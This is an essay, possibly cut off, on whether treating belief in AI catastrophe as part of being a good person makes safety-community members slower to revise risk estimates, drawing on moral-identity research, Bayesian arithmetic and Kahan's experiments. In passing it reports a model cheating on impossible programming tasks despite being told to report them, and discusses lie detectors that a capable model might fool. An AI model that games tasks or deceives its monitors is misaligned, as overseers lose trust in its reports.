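# When belief in AI risk becomes part of being a good person, and what that does to changing one's mind

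## The question, the communities and the terms

Some of the people who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a disaster just as permanent. This forecast could be wrong. Some who believe it may think of themselves as good people partly because they saw the danger, took it seriously and made sacrifices in response. This could make them slower to accept evidence that the danger is smaller than they thought. Whether it does is a psychological question, and answering it would not settle how dangerous AI is.

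In *I wanted to make the future good, not save it*, the blogger aelerinya, a French tech worker, gives an idea of what people give up. Aelerinya enjoyed building blockchain systems and expected a comfortable life, but then became convinced that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, might arrive soon and destroy everything. Safety work brought longer hours and more fear, but also "possibly the most meaningful work I could have". Aelerinya writes, "I am ready to sacrifice a lot of what I care about".

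Suppose someone in this position reads a reassuring result, such as one discussed in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* by the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Cundy and Gleave built detectors that flag when a language model is lying, then trained a model against those detectors, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso took this and similar findings as signs that alignment, the task of making AI systems do what their developers intend, is mostly working out. Another reader might dismiss the result because the model was weak and a cleverer one could learn to fool the detector. Both reactions can be honest, but an outside observer can't tell whether the second reader is weighing the evidence or protecting a belief they have made sacrifices for.

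### The safety communities

"Safety communities" here means the overlapping groups who work or campaign to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They include researchers in companies and non-profits, campaigners who want to pause AI development, and many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. They also include rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong and try to reason more accurately. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compares belonging to being a progressive or a conservative, because members share a set of concerns and don't formally join.

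The best-known statement of those concerns dates from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Agreeing with the statement is a poor test of who belongs to these communities, because much of the public seems to agree with it too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70% agreed with the same sentence, and a survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did.

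Members tend to go further and put a number on the danger, which they call p(doom). In September 2026 these numbers reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sets the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% beside the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Definitions of doom also vary, from literal extinction to the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society. Someone who switches definitions can seem to have changed their mind when they haven't, or the reverse. "AI risk belief" here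 means a person's judgement of how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

### Moral conviction and moral identity

A moral conviction is an attitude that a person feels is based on right and wrong. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, contrast it with preferences and conventions. Liking jazz is a preference, and people who like it tolerate people who don't. Driving on the right is a convention, and Americans think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but fine in Britain, because the rule only coordinates traffic. A moral conviction feels binding everywhere, regardless of the law or what one's friends think. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much their feelings about an issue reflect their core moral beliefs, or rest on fundamental questions of right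 and wrong. Moral conviction varies in degree and can change over time. Smoking was once mostly a matter of taste, but over the past half-century or so people have increasingly come to see it as a moral issue. Psychologists call this process moralization.

Strength of belief is different from moral conviction. An astronomer can be 99% sure that an asteroid will miss the Earth without thinking it is morally wrong to doubt it. Skitka and colleagues object to studies that use certainty or importance to measure moral conviction, because these sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite direction from moral conviction.

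This research is awkward to apply to AI because most of it concerns attitudes to issues such as abortion or capital punishment, while a belief about AI risk is a probability. A researcher can have a strong moral conviction that nobody should gamble with other people's lives and still be quite willing to revise a risk estimate of 20%. The important question is whether the moral conviction about conduct extends to the estimate.

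Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, define moral identity as a self-conception organised around moral traits, and their measure of it became a standard one. They first asked 228 business students to list the qualities of a moral person, then reduced the 376 answers to 19 traits. They kept the nine that at least 30% of the students had named: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. People who take the test picture someone with these traits, either themselves or someone else, and then rate a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

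The statements fall into two groups. One measures internalization, which is how central the traits are to a person's sense of self, for instance whether having them is an important part of who the person is. The other measures symbolization, which is how far the person shows the traits to others, for instance through clothes, hobbies or membership of organisations. The two are related but separate, with a correlation of 0.44 among 347 university alumni. Aquino and Reed also timed how quickly students paired moral words with "me". Students who were faster tended to score higher on internalization (a correlation of 0.33), but the link with symbolization was too weak to distinguish from chance.

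The scale has two drawbacks for this question. Almost everybody wants to be honest and kind, so the alumni averaged 4.6 out of 5 on internalization, which leaves little room to tell people apart. More seriously, the scale covers traits but not beliefs, so someone could get the top score without having heard of AI risk. The moral identity this report is concerned with is narrower. Being a good person is central to someone's self-image, and it includes holding a certain belief. To measure this, a researcher would have to add something like "takes the danger from AI seriously" to the traits and ask how much the person's sense of self depends on it.

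A person can belong to an AI safety community without making belief in AI risk part of their moral identity. They can go to the meetings for companionship, or take a safety job because it pays well and the problems are interesting. A person can also hold the belief as a private duty and avoid the meetings. Surveys and first-hand accounts are needed to find out how many people in the safety communities hold the belief as part of a moral identity.

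### How far a belief should move

Updating means changing the probability one gives to a claim when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, fixes the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

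The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio below 1 disconfirms the claim.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the lie-detector result had a 30% chance of turning up if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so her odds fall to 1 to 8, a probability of one in nine, or about 11%.

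A second reader also starts at 20% but thinks the result is nearly as likely in the dangerous case (54%) as in the other (60%). His ratio is 9/10, and he ends at about 18%. Both readers apply Bayes' rule correctly. They disagree only about the ratio, which the rule does not supply. Someone can therefore follow the rule exactly and still engage in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants.

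People disagree about which likelihood ratio to use. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. It complains that however well current models behave, a pessimist can always reply that a superintelligence would be very different. The reply may be right. If weak systems are equally likely to behave well whether or not strong ones turn out dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their good behaviour should not change anyone's mind. But if a test can only come out well or badly, and a good result is equally probable in both cases, then so is a bad result. A person who dismisses good behaviour in today's models on these grounds therefore cannot count bad behaviour in the same tests as evidence of danger.

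How far a person's probability moves also depends on where it started. A likelihood ratio of 1/2 takes one person from 90% to 82%, another from 20% to 11%, and a third from 5% to 2.6%. The third person moved only 2.4 percentage points, but all three halved their odds and so responded equally to the evidence.

### Probability, priority and membership

Arguments about whether safety researchers are open to evidence often conflate how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is, how much effort they think the problem deserves, and whether they belong to the group, though any one of these can change without the others.

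Alex Irpan, for example, took up AI safety work without joining a movement. In *Switching to AI Safety* (2024), he explains that he left robotics for the safety team at Google DeepMind after working through a list of questions and arriving at a p(doom) of around 2%. He thought a 2% risk "worth looking at". The arithmetic supports this, since a 2% chance of losing eight billion people comes to 160 million expected deaths. He also liked the research problem and says he was not calculating his expected impact. He separates the research field from the community around it, and reports not much affinity for effective altruism but no hatred of it.

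If a 2% risk is reason enough to take the job, then someone whose estimate falls from 20% to 2% can reasonably keep it. That update cuts the odds to about a twelfth and would take three or four independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made an update of about the same size. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of AI extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%, and still describes him as holding his post. *My AI vibes are shifting* records a smaller fall, from about 5% to 1%, and still calls AI "probably a very serious issue".

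Garriga-Alonso did leave, and he told Transformer that he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thought current methods would be enough. But his own post still lists reducing existential risk among the world's biggest problems. Other people might quit because they think their work isn't helping, even though their p(doom) hasn't changed. Leaving or staying is therefore weak evidence about what someone believes, and it is a mistake to treat staying in the field as proof of dogma.

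Membership is an equally loose guide to a person's views on AI risk. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses from people involved in effective altruism. About 70% called AI risk a top or near-top priority, including about 35% who called it a top priority, and the rest ranked it lower. More engaged respondents rated it higher, which could mean that involvement strengthens the concern or that concerned people get more involved.

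### Two hypotheses and a fair test

The weak hypothesis is that, among individuals equally sure of the danger, those who moralize the belief update less on evidence against it. Research on other topics makes this plausible. In the studies that Luttrell and Togans (2021) review, people who moralized an attitude more tended to change it less in response to persuasive arguments. Moralization still predicted the strength of an attitude after controlling for how certain people were of it and how important it was to them.

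The strong hypothesis, that the safety communities as a whole resist disconfirming evidence, does not follow from the weak one. If few members moralize the belief, or if the group gives enough credit for changing one's mind, the communities could update well even though some members do not. The strong hypothesis could also be true for reasons unrelated to morality. For example, Garriga-Alonso notes that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger, for the sake of their jobs and their self-importance. Sceptics and AI developers may be biased in the opposite direction for similar reasons. An engineer who sees herself as bringing cures to the sick may be slow to accept evidence that the danger is greater than she thought.

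To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need all sides to agree in advance which results would count against the danger. Agreement is hard to get afterwards. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, one reader responded to the claim that models are honest by saying that models lied to them every day. Another cited Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, according to which the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even though it had been asked to report such tasks. Several people then argued at length over whether invented quotations from a PDF were lies or errors. Garriga-Alonso later added to a footnote that a remark in it was naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post", so his reading of the evidence may have shifted again.

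The test also needs to measure the same people before and after they see the evidence, using one fixed definition of catastrophe. A survey of people who work in the field today would miss those who changed their minds and left, making the communities look more stubborn than they are. Small changes will be hard to detect even with repeated measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reports. Estimates that rough may not show a justified change from 20% to 18%.

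The study also needs a comparison group of people who are equally confident of the danger but don't see believing in it as part of being good. Otherwise ordinary confidence could be mistaken for moral resistance, since someone who puts the risk at 90% will still be worried after a result that should reassure them somewhat. Showing both groups some alarming evidence would also help. People who change their views little in either direction are merely cautious, whereas those who shift readily towards danger and barely away from it are biased.

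Finally, the answers must be private. After Hubinger gave his estimate in public, many people saw it as either a communications blunder or a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios. Someone whose employer, friends and funders will read their estimate has reasons to give a higher or lower number than they believe.

No study of the safety communities that meets all these conditions has come to light.

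## Theory: how a moral identity could change the way people update

People in the safety communities don't want a catastrophe, but they can still have a stake in having been right to fear one. If the danger turned out to be small, someone who had given up a comfortable career over AI risk would have to accept that the sacrifice achieved little. They might also have to admit that colleagues they thought reckless had judged better than they did. But they also want to live and to see their friends live, which should make them very glad of evidence that the danger is small. Theory can explain how either motive could affect their estimate of the risk, but not which motive is stronger.

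*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) is the usual starting point. Kunda, a psychologist, distinguishes two kinds of wish about how a piece of reasoning will turn out. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Even people with directional goals can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. But their goal biases which memories and rules of inference they use to build the case. People who want to think they will do well academically, for example, may recall more of their past successes than their failures. They feel they have looked at the facts objectively, and don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of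 objectivity" for this. Because of this illusion, asking worried researchers or sceptics whether they are being fair won't reveal much.

### Which evidence people look for

Kunda describes a search through memory. Her review mostly leaves out which people and information someone chooses to look at, but the idea extends naturally to reading. A safety researcher reading a reassuring paper might remember three times when a model deceived its testers, and none when a feared behaviour failed to appear. The researcher may also follow people who post every new case of misbehaviour, and see no posts about the days when nothing went wrong. A developer who spends all day watching a product work as intended may have few examples of misbehaviour to recall.

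Selective reading distorts an estimate even if the reader weighs each item correctly. Suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence about AI risk. Five are alarming, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five are reassuring, each with a ratio of 1/2. A reader who starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and reads all ten finishes at 20%, because the five doublings and five halvings cancel out. A reader who sees all five alarming items but only three of the reassuring ones finishes at 50%, because this reader mistakenly treats the eight items as a fair sample of the evidence.

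Other people can do some of the searching for justifications. Williams (2022), in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations*, starts from Kunda's point that people can only believe what they can find a way to justify. He argues that when many people want similar beliefs, others compete to supply the justifications in return for money and social rewards. Williams, a philosopher, illustrates this with political media, but something similar could happen around AI. The comments on Garriga-Alonso's optimistic post offered several reasons to discount it, so a reader who wanted a reason didn't have to think of one. However, a healthy research field would also produce such comments, since researchers earn respect by finding flaws in new results. In a market for rationalisations, alarming results would attract less criticism than optimistic ones with equally serious flaws.

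### How hard they test it

People can also read everything and still examine the unwelcome items more harshly. To see how much this could matter, suppose a reader who moralizes AI risk gives alarming items their full weight and reassuring ones half. Halving the weight of an item means halving the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the same as taking the ratio's square root. A ratio of 1/2 therefore becomes about 0.71. With the same ten items and the same starting point:

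fair reader: 1/4 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1/4, a probability of 20%

reader who half-weights reassurance: 1/4 × 2⁵ × 0.71⁵ ≈ 1.41, a probability of 59%

The biased reader updates on every item, but a single reassuring one moves them only from 20% to 15%, where a fair reader would go to 11%. They lower their estimate five times out of ten, so they could sincerely describe themselves as open to evidence. Ten more items, again half of them reassuring, would raise their estimate to 89%.

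A reader who finds the alarming items unwelcome, and gives those half weight instead, goes from 20% to 4%. The two readers started with the same estimate and read the same items, but they finish 55 percentage points apart. A third reader who gives everything half weight ends at 20%, like the fair one. Discounting all evidence equally does no damage when the evidence is balanced, although it would slow the reader down if most of the evidence favoured one side.

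The discount of one half is only an illustration. If the reader discounted reassuring items by only a tenth, the ten items would move them from 20% to 26%. Kunda's account implies that the discount should vary with the evidence, because people accept unwelcome conclusions when they can't find a respectable objection. Objections are easy to find in debates about AI risk, since people on either side can usually reply that results from today's systems won't carry over to stronger ones.

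Morality in particular might make someone test evidence unevenly because they may think it gives them a legitimate reason to. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) reports three studies on what people think others ought to believe in everyday situations. One dilemma of this kind is whether to believe that a friend committed a crime. Participants often accepted moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that an impartial look at the evidence wouldn't support. They asked for less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs than for morally risky ones, and sometimes treated a belief's moral value as a reason to hold it. Such people may not need an illusion of objectivity, because they may think a good friend ought to lean one way.

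"AI is probably safe" is a morally risky belief because acting on it could get people killed if it is false, so it makes sense to demand strong evidence before acting on it. An airline shouldn't fly a plane that has a 1% chance of crashing, but the engineer who grounds the plane should still write down 1%, not 10%. The high standard of proof applies to the decision about flying, and the estimate is one input to that decision. Someone who sees worry about AI as part of being good could confuse the two, because giving a lower number might feel like neglecting the people at risk. They would then go from "nobody has shown it is safe" to "it is probably dangerous". Cusimano and Lombrozo's findings make it more plausible that people make this mistake, but their questions were about other people's beliefs in ordinary life, not anyone's estimate of AI risk.

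### Distrust without a motive

Kunda begins her article with an objection that badly damaged research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s. Critics argued that they could explain every supposed case without any motive, because people might be drawing the conclusions that seemed most plausible given what they already believed. The same problem arises when people distrust a source on AI risk, since their distrust may come from what they already believe rather than from a motive.

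Suppose an AI company announces that its model has passed a safety test. If the company is reliable, the probability of this announcement is 0.25 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2. Now suppose a reader thinks the company is reliable only half the time. The rest of the time its announcements are uninformative, and this one has a probability of 0.5 whatever the truth is. Then:

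probability of the announcement if the danger is real: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375

probability if it is not: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

likelihood ratio: 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75

This reader has no preferred outcome, but gives the announcement slightly less weight than the motivated reader did (0.75 against 0.71, where 1 would mean ignoring it). If the five reassuring items came from different companies that the reader distrusted in this way, and the reader fully trusted the five alarming items, the estimate would rise from 20% to 65%.

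The result also changes if all five announcements come from one company. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that this company is reliable throughout and that everything it announces is uninformative. The five announcements together then have a ratio of 0.52, which makes them worth slightly less than a single announcement from a company known to be reliable (0.5). The reader finishes at 80%, well above the motivated reader's 59%. An outsider who saw only the final numbers would wrongly conclude that this reader, rather than the motivated one, was biased.

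Trust can be motivated too. A reader might believe a company's alarming findings and doubt its reassuring ones because the alarming ones are welcome. Or the reader might have noticed that companies usually gain from reassuring their customers, which makes an admission of danger more credible. That reasoning is weaker if alarm is good marketing, as some people suspected when Hubinger gave his estimate. To test whether distrust is motivated, a researcher could ask people how much they trust a source before telling them what it found.

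### What they say in public

A person can also believe one estimate and state another. A researcher whose private estimate has dropped from 20% to 5% may go on saying 20% at work, to avoid disappointing friends or worrying a funder. The researcher's own updating is fine, but colleagues who hear "20%" will take it as an informed opinion and may keep their own estimates high because of it.

Some philosophers argue that social pressure also changes the belief itself. In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams defends the hypothesis that people sometimes form beliefs according to unconscious expectations of how others will react. Other people often reward ungrounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. In *A tribal mind*, Funkhouser (2020) treats some beliefs of this kind, such as climate change denial, as signals. Other members of the group notice the belief and treat the believer more favourably.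 On his website for *The Signaling Mind*, a book in progress, Funkhouser describes such beliefs as "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". On this view, the researcher who says 20% also believes it privately, and approval has helped to keep the private estimate there.

Moral communities can apply more pressure than other groups because they punish dissent. Melting Asphalt's *Religious Beliefs are Shibboleths* argues that once such a community decides that a wrong belief is cheating, its members will turn on heretics as they would on tax evaders. For this to happen in the safety communities, members would have to treat a low p(doom) as a betrayal in itself, not just disapprove of reckless companies.

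In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, Westra argues that people use one concept of belief to track what others take to be true, which helps predict what they will do, and another to track others' social identities. A listener who hears "My p(doom) is 30%" might use it to guess whether the speaker is saving for retirement, or to work out which group the speaker identifies with.

False beliefs can harm the people who hold them, which should limit how far social rewards can distort those beliefs. In *Thoughts for Sale*, Funkhouser gives the example of Covid scepticism, which may win approval in some circles but harms the sceptic who turns down a vaccine. With AI risk, the harm depends on what the person does with their estimate. One individual's p(doom) has almost no effect on whether a catastrophe happens, so someone who only talks about it can be badly wrong with little harm to themselves.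 Someone about to choose a career or decide whether to have children has much more reason to get it right. If social rewards are inflating estimates, the inflation should therefore be greatest among people who face no such decision. If estimates are inflated because people are reluctant to admit that a sacrifice was wasted, those who have already given up the most should show the most inflation.

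*Showing our seams*, a reply to an earlier paper by Funkhouser, objects that his account left out beliefs that serve as signals to oneself. People high in internalization, the private half of Aquino and Reed's scale, might keep their estimate of AI risk high even when completely alone, because it reassures them that they take the danger seriously. An anonymous questionnaire might free people high in symbolization, the outward half, to give a lower estimate.

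### Who stays in the group

A group can appear to resist evidence even when every member accepts it. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggests that when a group's beliefs suffer a shock, the most doubtful members may leave first, so those who remain are on average more committed than the original group. He compares this to physicists cooling trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which leaves the rest colder on average. He proposed this as an alternative to the usual explanation, that people who have made irrevocable sacrifices for a belief become more fanatical to avoid admitting a mistake.

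A hypothetical group has 100 members. Sixty put AI risk at 40% and the other 40 put it at 15%, so the average is 30%. After some reassuring evidence arrives, the 60 lower their estimates to 35%, while the other 40 lower theirs to 5% and leave the group. Everyone has lowered their estimate, but the average among current members has risen from 30% to 35%. A researcher who tracked all 100 people would find that their average had fallen to 23%.

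The effect in this example doesn't depend on those who stayed resisting the evidence. The people who left did move further than those who stayed, which might suggest resistance. But if the 40 who left had given the evidence the same weight as the 60 who stayed, they would have fallen to about 12.5%, and the average among the remaining 60 would still have been 35%.

The examples in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* are anecdotes. On a mailing list about transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, a small faction insulted every libertarian until most of them quit, and the list's politics shifted left. After the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with Nathaniel Branden became known, many of her followers broke away with him, and the Ayn Rand Institute is "reportedly" more fanatical than the original circle. Nobody measured the members' views before and after, so the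 people who stayed may have changed too. Yudkowsky expects some of them to, because they now hear arguments from only one side. Departures can therefore cause the selective exposure to evidence described earlier, even in a group that didn't have it before.

Departures raise the average only if people with lower estimates are more likely to leave. That isn't certain in AI safety, where Irpan thought a risk of 2% was reason enough to join. Some people might leave because their estimate rose and they decided research was hopeless, which would pull the average down. New arrivals can also raise the average without anyone changing their mind. If 25 people who put the risk at 50% join 100 people whose average is 30%, the average becomes 34%.

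### When the moral ideal is to follow the evidence

The discussion so far has been about people for whom being a good person means holding a certain belief. Many rationalists would say that it means following the evidence wherever it goes. Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016), in *Moralized Rationality*, developed a nine-item scale for this attitude. One item reads, "Holding on to beliefs when there is substantial evidence against them is immoral." They also measured how important being rational was to people personally. The two attitudes were distinct, with a correlation of only about 0.3, and respondents agreed much more strongly that rationality mattered to them than that it was a moral duty.

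Ståhl and colleagues suggest that people who moralize rationality may be less prone to motivated reasoning. These people hold a way of forming beliefs sacred, so they should be willing to give up even a moralized belief when the evidence contradicts it. For AI, this reverses the usual prediction, because a rationalist with a strong moral identity should accept reassuring evidence faster than an equally worried person who doesn't moralize rationality.

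The 2016 studies did not test this; they measured how people who moralize rationality treat others. In one, about 250 participants read about a doctor who advised a patient to pray, either as a placebo or because he thought God would answer. Participants who scored high on moralizing rationality wanted to punish the doctor who believed in divine help more (3.96 on a scale from 1 to 7) than the one who believed in placebos (2.22). Low scorers made almost no distinction (2.28 and 2.02). In another study, 311 students and university staff said how they would divide $50 among six invented charities. Each extra point on the moralization scale was associated with giving about $2 more to a charity that combats irrational beliefs.

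People can be stricter about other people's irrationality than about their own, so a high score for moralizing rationality doesn't show that someone lives by the ideal. In a sample of about 180 people, those who moralized rationality were less inclined to manage the impression they made on others (a correlation of −0.21), which is slight evidence that they aren't merely showing off. People who said that being rational was important to them personally were more likely to hold flattering views of themselves, such as that they never regret their decisions (0.24), so saying that one cares about being rational is poor evidence of being rational.

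Kunda's review of accuracy goals helps show when the ideal would affect conduct. When experimenters made people want to be accurate, for example by warning them that they would have to justify their judgements to others, several common biases shrank. In Tetlock's experiments, the warning worked if people heard it before they saw the information, but not if they heard it afterwards, just before making their judgement. By analogy, a researcher who remembers to be fair-minded only when writing up an opinion on a paper, after reading it, may be too late.

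People also need a better method to switch to. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, people who expected to justify their judgements thought harder but let irrelevant information influence them more. There is no agreed method for working out the likelihood ratios for AI risk, so someone who tries very hard to be rational about them may just produce more elaborate arguments.

The ideal of clear thinking can also merge with the belief it is supposed to keep in check. If members of a group come to see worry about AI as the mark of a clear thinker, then anyone who becomes less worried will seem to be thinking less clearly, and the group's respect for reason will make dissent harder. Sceptics who see themselves as the only sober people among doomsayers have the same problem. A group that lives by the ideal would probably give someone who lowers their risk estimate from 20% to 5% as much credit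 as someone who raises it from 5% to 20% for equally good reasons. It would also help if members said in advance which results would lower their estimates, and then lowered them when those results came in.

Even then, faster updating is not always better. Suppose the reader from the earlier example is so anxious to be fair that they give reassuring items one and a half times their proper weight. They end at 4%, the same as the reader who gave alarming items half their proper weight. In a group that admires people for changing their minds, a dramatic change of mind can be a way to win approval.

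### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these processes may operate at once, but each should leave some evidence that the others would not. If people who moralize AI risk differ from people who don't because they search selectively, then giving everyone the same complete set of evidence should remove the difference. If they differ because they test unwelcome evidence harder, the difference should remain, and their opinion of a study's methods should change when an experimenter reverses only the result.

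That would not rule out an explanation without motives, because a surprising result can be a fair reason to doubt a study. People who moralize AI risk but put the chance of catastrophe at only 20% are the most useful for telling the two explanations apart. They think a catastrophe is unlikely, so if they judge studies by plausibility, they should be more suspicious of alarming ones. If a moral motive guides them, they should be more suspicious of reassuring ones.

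If people discount reassuring evidence because they distrust the company that produced it, the discount should shrink when an independent laboratory repeats the result. They should also doubt the company's claims on matters with no moral importance, such as how fast its model runs.

If people are only adjusting what they say, their anonymous answers should differ from their public ones. If social rewards have changed what they believe, anonymity should make little difference at first, but their estimates should drift when they move to a job or city where people think differently, even if they learn nothing new about AI. If the belief is a signal to oneself, it could stay the same both under anonymity and after the move. Self-signaling would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary directional goal, and may be one source of such goals.

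The exit effect can move a group's average belief the wrong way even when every member updates properly and reports the result honestly, because the membership changes. Researchers who surveyed only current members would see a stubborn group, even if following the same people over time, including those who left, would show normal updating.

If people who moralize rationality act on that ideal, those with a strong moral identity should change their minds more than others in response to unwelcome evidence, whether they are sceptics who see alarming results or worried people who see reassuring ones. If they only profess the ideal, people who score high on the scale will condemn their opponents' errors more severely than others do, but will be no quicker to correct their own.

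## Experiments on group identity and the reading of evidence

Experimenters have run versions of these tests on other subjects, mostly American politics. The best known are by Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, and his colleagues, who study whether people interpret evidence about risks in ways that fit their group's views. The two experiments described here used members of the public, and neither was about AI. But one concerned a new technology that few people had heard of, and the other tested whether people who are good with numbers are more biased than others. Critics often suspect AI safety researchers of this kind of bias, on the theory that clever people are better at talking themselves into things.

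### Cultural cognition

Cultural cognition is Kahan's term for people's tendency to fit their factual beliefs about a risky activity to their values. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) explains that people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society, and that behaviour they look down on is dangerous, than to believe the opposite.

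Two scales measure values. One has 12 questions and runs from hierarchy (approving of ranks and chains of command) to egalitarianism (disliking them). The other has 18 questions and runs from individualism (wanting people left to make their own arrangements) to communitarianism (wanting them to look after one another). The scales are separate, so a person can be both hierarchical and communitarian.

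Kahan and colleagues expect individualists to play down the dangers of new technology, because taking them seriously would justify restricting markets. They expect hierarchical people to do the same, because talk of danger sounds like an attack on the people in charge. They expect egalitarians and communitarians to believe in the dangers more readily, egalitarians because they resent industry as a source of inequality and communitarians because they associate business with selfishness.

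The AI safety communities don't fit this scheme neatly. Aelerinya enjoyed building blockchain systems before coming to fear AI, and Irpan worked in robotics, so neither seems to have started out disliking technology. If group loyalty affects what such people believe about AI, the group is probably much smaller and newer than "egalitarians" or "individualists".

Kahan explains cultural cognition as identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning that protects people's standing in a group they value. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a citizen who holds an opinion their group rejects can lose friends, trust and even work. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, conclude that it can be rational for individuals to read evidence in their group's favour, even though everyone is worse off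 when they all do it. They also think the conditions that produce this behaviour are rare. Americans don't divide into camps over whether antibiotics work, for example, because nobody's standing depends on the answer.

### The nanotechnology experiment

In December 2006, Kahan's team surveyed 1,862 American adults about nanotechnology, which means measuring and making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. Over 80% had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 participants read only a short, neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as cheaper energy and food containers that kill bacteria, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles and invisible devices for spying on people. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater, and the team scored the answers from 1 (risks much greater) to 4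 (benefits much greater).

| Average score | Definition only | Benefits and risks as well |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The extra information made no difference on average, but it pushed people with opposite values apart. Among people who had read only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Among those who had read both paragraphs, egalitarian communitarians were 0.24 points less favourable. The difference between the groups had shifted by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the three-point scale.

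The effect is modest, and Kahan's team used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and make statistical significance easier to reach. But two paragraphs were enough to produce the effect, and the team expected people to divide further in ordinary life, where they choose what they read.

It is less clear that the participants were biased, because whether the risks of a technology "outweigh" its benefits is partly a question of values. Someone who cares much more about privacy than about stain-resistant clothing, another of the benefits, can reasonably reach a different answer from someone with other priorities who read the same two paragraphs. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, make this criticism of research on attitudes to new technologies, and point out that even experts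 often can't say how to weigh the risks against the benefits. A similar study of AI should ask participants separately how likely a catastrophe is and how much anyone should give up to prevent it.

The experiment compared two sets of people instead of questioning the same people twice. Kahan's team chose this design because people who answer a question twice may change their answer just to look open-minded. But this design can't show how far any one person's opinion moved. Most participants also had no settled opinion to give up, unlike someone who has worried about AI for ten years. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people come to disagree over a technology than about how they revise a belief they already hold.

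The survey also suggests that experts and enthusiasts may favour a technology before they learn much about it. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits were greater than its risks, against 47% of the rest. Kahan's explanation, in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), is that people who like technology and think it can be safe tend to hear about new technologies first. This fits the other results better than the idea that learning about nanotechnology reassures people. The familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, nuclear power and private gun ownership, which knowing about nanotechnology can't explain, and reading the two paragraphs didn't make the unfamiliar group more favourable.

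Self-selection also affects any comparison of opinions about AI. People already inclined to worry may be more likely to study AI risk, and people already optimistic may be more likely to build AI products. Both groups know more than the public, but neither group's average opinion shows how the evidence would affect someone with no prior leaning.

### A trap in a table

Kahan's best-known experiment avoided the problem of values by asking a question with a right answer. His team wanted to know why people keep disagreeing about facts when good evidence is available. If they disagree because they don't understand the evidence, people who are better with numbers should disagree less. But those people could disagree more if they use their understanding to defend their group.

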